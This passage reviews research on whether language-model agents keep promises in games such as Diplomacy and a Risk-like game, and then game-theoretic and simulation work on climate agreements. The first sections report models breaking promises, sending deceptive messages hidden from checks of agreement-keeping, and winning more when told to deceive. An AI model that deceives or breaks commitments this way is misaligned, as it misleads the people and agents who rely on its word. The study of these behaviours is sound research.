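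More recent experiments use general language models without special training for the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified a promise in the messages, and another judged whether the model's next moves kept it. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2.

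| Promises broken | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a model can do nothing and still keep a promise not to interfere, but it must write a correct order to keep a promise of support. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise and report elsewhere that models often wrote invalid support orders, so some of these breaches are probably mistakes. Three judges agreed only moderately in a check of 50 messages, so the judging was also imperfect.

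A mistake does as much damage as a betrayal to an ally who needed the support. But punishment deters only deliberate breaches. A sanctioning agent playing against one of these models might spend much of the game punishing errors, to its own disadvantage.

Punishment also has to last. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all the other players regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over in one round of messages. Apologies and lies worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Mistral-Small played all the other players, so other models may be harder to win over. DeepMind's sanctioning agents never forgave a breach and did not read messages, so an apology could not stop them from punishing it.

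What players talk about may also matter. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, analysed messages from human games and found that talk about specific moves was most strongly linked to gaining supply centres, though the correlation was only 0.24. They argue that detailed plans are hard to fake and so signal real cooperation. Another possible explanation is that players in a strong position have more moves to discuss.

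### Does breaking a promise pay?

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in a simpler game of conquest based on Risk. Four players with secret objectives can make private, non-binding agreements. Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI agents, and the researchers then ran AI-only games from the same starting positions.

People kept 65.4% of their agreements and a mix of six models kept 70.2%, which is not a significant difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. Yet its private reasoning showed that it sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mix of models. An agent can mislead others without breaking an agreement, for example by hiding that it wants the same region as its ally, so a principal who checked only whether agents kept their agreements would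 miss such deception.

O'Neill and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions. Telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Telling them to bargain harder or to ask for more help each raised it to 30.9%, so deception wasn't clearly better than tough bargaining. Since each game has only one winner, these gains would disappear if every player followed the same instruction. Being unable to negotiate lowered the win rate to 12.3%, and it also hurt agents in the DeepMind study.

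In a game played only once, nobody can punish a broken promise later. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine frontier models on six such games. Each model announced an action publicly and then chose its actual action privately. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. Some of these departures made everyone better off, so the figure does not measure selfishness.

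Repeating the game doesn't reliably make models keep their commitments. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often copies of the same model broke their commitments over ten rounds. In a public goods game, the rate fell from 97% to 5% for a GPT model and from 100% to 8% for a Claude model. In the diner's dilemma, where people who split a restaurant bill are tempted to order expensive dishes, the GPT model broke at least 90% of its commitments in every round. A falling rate may not mean more cooperation, because agents can also lower it by no longer promising to contribute.

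Players may reject an agreement even when it would be binding. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight a war in which a win earns three points and an accepted peace offer ends the match with one point each. The models accepted only one of 14 peace offers. If fighting always produces one winner and the loser gets nothing, fighting yields three points in total and peace only two. If both sides judge their chances correctly and care only about their average score, at least one of them does better by refusing peace.

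## Climate agreements that members can decline or leave

A country that stays out of a climate agreement still benefits when the members cut their emissions, because the cuts slow warming everywhere. It can therefore gain more by refusing than by signing, as long as enough others sign, which economists call free-riding. This differs from a war game, where a player that rejects a peace offer stays at war.

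### Hoping that others will join

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier work on the Coase theorem, which predicts efficient agreements, overlooked the voluntary decision to take part. Each party first makes this decision on its own, and only those that join then bargain.

In an invented example, ten countries could fund a research programme on low-emission steel, and anyone may use the results. The programme costs 100, split equally among the countries that join, and is worth 30 to each of the ten. Three countries would gain only 90 between them, so the programme needs at least four members.

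| Members | Each member pays | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer (no programme) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | – |

If all ten countries joined, any one of them could gain 30 instead of 20 by staying out. Staying out remains better for each member until only four are left. If one of those four stays out, the programme ends and that country loses 5. Having exactly four members is therefore an equilibrium, and it is efficient because the ten countries still gain 200 in total. Having no members is also an equilibrium, because a single member could not pay for the programme.

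Nothing determines which of the 210 possible groups of four countries should pay. Suppose the countries decide at the same time, without coordinating, and each joins with the same probability. Compared with staying out, a country that joins gains 5 if exactly three others join and loses between 10 and 20 if four or more do. In equilibrium, joining and staying out have the same expected payoff, which happens when each country joins with a probability of about 13%. At least four countries then join only 3% of the time, and each country expects to gain 0.6 instead of 20.

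Dixit and Olson found a similar range of outcomes in their model, from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient equilibrium disappears with even very small transaction costs. In the example, a joining cost of 6 per country, perhaps for negotiators and lawyers, would turn the gain of 5 in a group of four into a loss of 1, and nobody would join.

Giving every member a veto would protect members from a bill of more than 30, but it would not make staying out less attractive. If five countries have joined, each gains 10, and a member that vetoes the programme gets 0. The same country could have gained 30 by never joining, because the other four would have gone ahead.

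*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) finds that even when members can exclude outsiders from a good, a party may gain by staying out and negotiating access later. Suppose a country would pay 18 to join a programme at the start and would get a benefit of 30. Once the others have paid for the programme, selling the country access costs them nothing. If the two sides split the benefit equally, the country pays 15 instead of 18.

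### Requiring a minimum number of members

No authority can force sovereign countries to join a treaty, so they cannot rely on the form of coercion that Dixit and Olson use to restore efficiency. A treaty can instead include a minimum-participation clause, which lets it take effect only if enough countries sign. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause, although researchers know little about how well these clauses work.

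The clause makes it riskier for a country to stay out and rely on the others. If the steel programme requires all ten countries, a country that stays out gets nothing. Signing carries no risk, because signatories lose nothing if the treaty never takes effect. The table shows the results for lower minimums if the countries again decide at the same time and each signs with the same probability.

| Minimum number of members | Chance that each country signs | Chance that the programme goes ahead |
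|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 3% |
| 7 | 66% | 54% |
| 9 | 94% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

A minimum of ten works best here because every country benefits and none makes a mistake. But it also gives every country a veto. If each has a 5% chance of failing to ratify for domestic reasons, all ten ratify only 60% of the time. (The contracts between Christoffersen and colleagues' learning agents had the same strict rule.)

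The clause also has to be credible. If seven countries sign a treaty that requires ten, each would gain 15.7 by dropping the clause and going ahead. A country that expects this will stay out.

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model countries that choose the minimum participation level themselves. In their equilibrium, some countries sign and others stay out, and the clause keeps the signatories from leaving. In a 2003 version of the paper, Carraro and colleagues argue that this is why countries that don't intend to sign still agree to the clause. In the steel example, an outsider gains 30 whenever the programme goes ahead, so it too would prefer a minimum of seven to a minimum of four.

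### Once everyone has signed

Countries can also leave after joining. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) asks whether countries eventually sign one agreement that covers them all, and whether it lasts. His main example is countries that link their markets for emission permits and coordinate their emission limits. Groups that have already linked can sign wider agreements with other countries or groups.

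Signing an agreement requires the consent of every country it covers. Heitzig compares two rules for ending one. Under the stricter rule, everyone bound by the widest agreement that would end must consent. Under the other, a single member can cancel the agreement. Under both rules, cancelling an agreement also cancels any wider agreement built on it, because one of the wider agreement's signatories no longer exists.

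Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everyone lasts once reached, under either rule and however patient the countries are. To see why one-member exit doesn't undo it, suppose that A and B linked their markets and then signed a global agreement with C. If A cancels the global agreement, the countries return to the situation in which A preferred to sign it. If A cancels its link with B, the global agreement ends too. But A could have got the same result by cancelling that link before signing the global agreement, so it would not have signed if it had wanted that result.

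This proof assumes that no party has private information or makes mistakes, and that circumstances don't change after the signing. It therefore doesn't cover a new government that dislikes the agreement the last one signed.

Heitzig also does not analyse a common kind of exit, in which one member withdraws and the others stay. This is probably the most important case for climate treaties. He supports the one-member rule by pointing to the withdrawal clause in the Paris Agreement, but a country that leaves the Paris Agreement does not end it for everyone else. In his model, a country that leaves cancels the whole agreement, so it can't free-ride on the others.

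### Getting everyone to sign

It is harder to prove that the countries will reach a global agreement in the first place. They may agree that it has the largest total gain but disagree about the terms, which depend on what they signed before. Heitzig gives an example with three identical countries:

| Agreements in force | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| A and B only | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
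| All three, signed at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| All three, after A and B linked first | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 13.5 |

When A and B link, C free-rides and gains four times as much as either of them. If C then joins, the three split the additional surplus of 3 equally, so C still ends up with more than A or B. Each country would therefore prefer that the other two link first.

The model does not specify who may propose an agreement. It requires that every country whose consent is needed for a change expects to do at least as well from the change as from continued negotiation. It also requires that no subset of those countries prefers another change it could make on its own. Leaving things as they are counts as an alternative, and any country can call for it. Heitzig also describes a protocol that leads to this behaviour. A randomly chosen country makes a proposal, others may offer substitutes,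 and the surviving proposal takes effect only if every country whose consent it needs accepts it.

Under these assumptions, the countries either reach a global agreement or keep forming and dissolving smaller ones forever. (With one-member exit, the proof also excludes certain exact ties.) Heitzig proves that they reach the global agreement in each of these cases:

- There are only three countries, as in the table.
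- The countries care little enough about the future, and every agreement benefits its own signatories.
- Each country prefers even its worst version of the global agreement to its best smaller arrangement. The proof is complete if ending an agreement needs everyone's consent, but one possible exception remains if a single member can end it.

The last condition is hard to meet. The three countries in the table don't meet it, because C gets 4.5 when A and B link without C, but only 4 in a global agreement signed after B and C have linked.

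With four countries, the conflict can be much larger. In another of Heitzig's examples, a global agreement is worth 256 in total. If all four sign at once, A and B get 4 each, and C and D get 116 and 132. If A and B link first and everyone signs afterwards, A and B get 124 each, and C and D get 4 each. Heitzig originally found that two pairs could keep forming and dissolving their links without ever signing a global agreement, because at each point the countries that would do badly out of signing refused.

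He later changed the definition of a worthwhile move, so the example no longer works. In a cycle that always follows the same order, each country's prospects return to where they started, so they cannot improve at every step. At some point, a country would rather stay where it is, and the model lets it do so. The paper's discussion section still includes the claim that this kind of failure occurs, but the paper's newer theorem rules it out. Nobody knows whether countries could cycle forever in a random order.

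The paper is a single-author preprint. Heitzig used Anthropic's Claude to help find proofs and counterexamples, and he says he checked all the results.

### Sharing long-term gains

A country's share of the surplus can depend on this period's payoffs or on everything it expects to follow from the agreement. Heitzig's original rule uses only this period's payoffs. Under this rule, joining a global agreement raises every country's payoff in that period, but a country may still refuse because it expects better terms later.

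Under the alternative rule, the signatories divide the change in their expected long-term payoffs, so everyone gains over the long term from signing the global agreement. Heitzig proves that if every agreement benefits its signatories jointly in this sense, nobody ever cancels one. The n countries then reach the global agreement in at most n − 1 steps, under either exit rule and at any level of patience.

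Whether agreements benefit their signatories in this sense depends on how the negotiations will unfold, so nobody can check it from the payoffs alone. Countries also have to forecast an agreement's effects before they can divide its surplus. The side payments may become very large. In one set of calculations where the countries kept cycling, the largest payment rose from 64 at a discount factor of 0.5 to about 30,000 at 0.9999. The model assumes that countries can always make such payments. If payments were limited, a global agreement might leave some country worse off, and a smaller agreement could last forever.

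### Why fast negotiation is the hard case

Patience may help countries cooperate, since patient countries care more about future gains, but it also lets them hold out for better terms. In each round without a global agreement, the group loses (1 − δ) times the difference between its current total payoff and the total under a global agreement. In the four-country example, the total is 240 if nobody has signed anything, which is 16 less than under a global agreement. If a round takes a day and payoffs lose 10% of their value per day, the group loses 1.6 from another round. If a round takes a second, it loses about 0.00002. A full day of delay still means a loss of 1.6, but a single refusal now delays agreement by only a second, while better terms could be worth 120 to A.

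When two equally patient parties take turns making offers, fast rounds only make the split more even. But with four or more parties that can cancel their agreements, a country may hope for better terms after every change. Heitzig's most important open case combines very fast rounds, exit by a single member and the division of current gains. He considers this combination the most realistic for software agents, but he can neither prove that they reach a global agreement nor find an example in which they don't.

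He suggests designing such agents to divide long-term gains and, where possible, to require everyone's consent to end an agreement. No authority above governments could enforce such a rule, but software agents could place collateral in escrow, post bonds that they lose if they leave, or have a shared program carry out the agreement.

A bond deters an agent from leaving only if it exceeds what the agent would gain by leaving, so a bond of 50 will not stop an agent that would gain 60. A shared program that keeps running until everyone agrees to stop it comes closer to the rule in the model. None of these tools affects a free-rider that never signed.

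Heitzig also warns that an agreement that is hard to leave can become a trap in practice, though not in his model, because nothing ever changes there. An agreement among all the agents might also be a cartel that harms everyone else.

### Simulated climate negotiations

Computer simulations can include differences and delays that are hard to handle in a proof. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, which combines a model of the climate and the world economy with negotiations between fictitious regions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning represents each region. Every five simulated years, it decides how much to save and trade, how much to cut emissions, and what tariffs to charge.

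The basic negotiation protocol has two stages. At the proposal stage, each region sends every other region two minimum rates for cutting emissions, one for itself and one for the recipient. At the evaluation stage, each region accepts or rejects the proposals it received. Each region must then cut emissions at no less than the highest minimum rate set for it in any of its agreements. On average over 100 runs, temperatures rose less with this protocol than without negotiation.

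The program made these agreements binding by removing any action that would break them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic than letting regions break agreements and face higher tariffs or a worse reputation. The experiment therefore tests whether the agents could find useful agreements, not whether they would have kept them.

RICE-N can also simulate climate clubs, an idea from the economist William Nordhaus. Members commit to a minimum rate of emission cuts and charge a tariff on imports from outsiders. The tariff makes staying out less attractive, which a veto does not. In the steel example, a fifth member would have to pay 20, so it would join if staying out would cost it more than 20 in tariffs.

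*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, October 2026) reported an experiment in which agents could break their agreements. In each year from 2016 to 2085, four identical agents, each representing a country or region, could cut emissions from energy, methane and land use, and invest in protection against climate damage. An agent's reward was lower the more damage it suffered and the more its policies cost.

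Each year, every agent offered each of the others a bilateral agreement on methane. The offer contained a promise and a request, each set at no effort, half effort or full effort. Each recipient accepted or rejected its offer, and all the agents then chose their actual policies. An agent with several agreements had to meet the highest commitment it had accepted. In the non-binding version, there was no direct penalty for breaking a commitment.

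The non-binding agreements did not stop free-riding. At each of three levels of climate damage, the agents did worse as a group than under a fixed policy of equal effort, by about 1% at the lowest level and 8 to 10% at the highest. At the medium level, individual agents' shares of the total effort ranged from 13% to 46%. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues did not report results without negotiation, so it is unclear whether the non-binding talks helped at all.

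The researchers then added a fixed penalty for breaking a commitment. The table shows the range of results over three training runs at the medium level of damage. The group's reward excludes the penalties, and values closer to zero are better. Equal effort would have given a group reward of −87.12 and a peak warming of 1.51 °C.

| Penalty | Group's reward | Peak warming | Highest average commitment of any agent | Commitments broken |
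|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 °C | – | – |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C | 0.68 | 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 °C | 0.83 | None |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C | 0.32 | None |

Even a low penalty improved the reward and reduced warming, and a medium penalty eliminated breaches. With a high penalty, the agents avoided ambitious commitments. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that strong enforcement discourages participation.

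The evidence that a high penalty harms the climate is weaker. Peak warming was practically the same with a high penalty as with a medium one, although the agents promised less under the high one. The best run with a high penalty came close to the results with a medium one, and three runs are too few to tell how often the worse results would occur. The agents were also identical, whereas real countries differ in wealth, the damage they face and the cost of cutting emissions.

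An agent could avoid every penalty by accepting no proposals, and with the high penalty at least one agent did so for all 70 years. The agreements had no minimum-participation clause, so the other agents could still make them, and an agent that stayed out benefited from any emissions the others cut.
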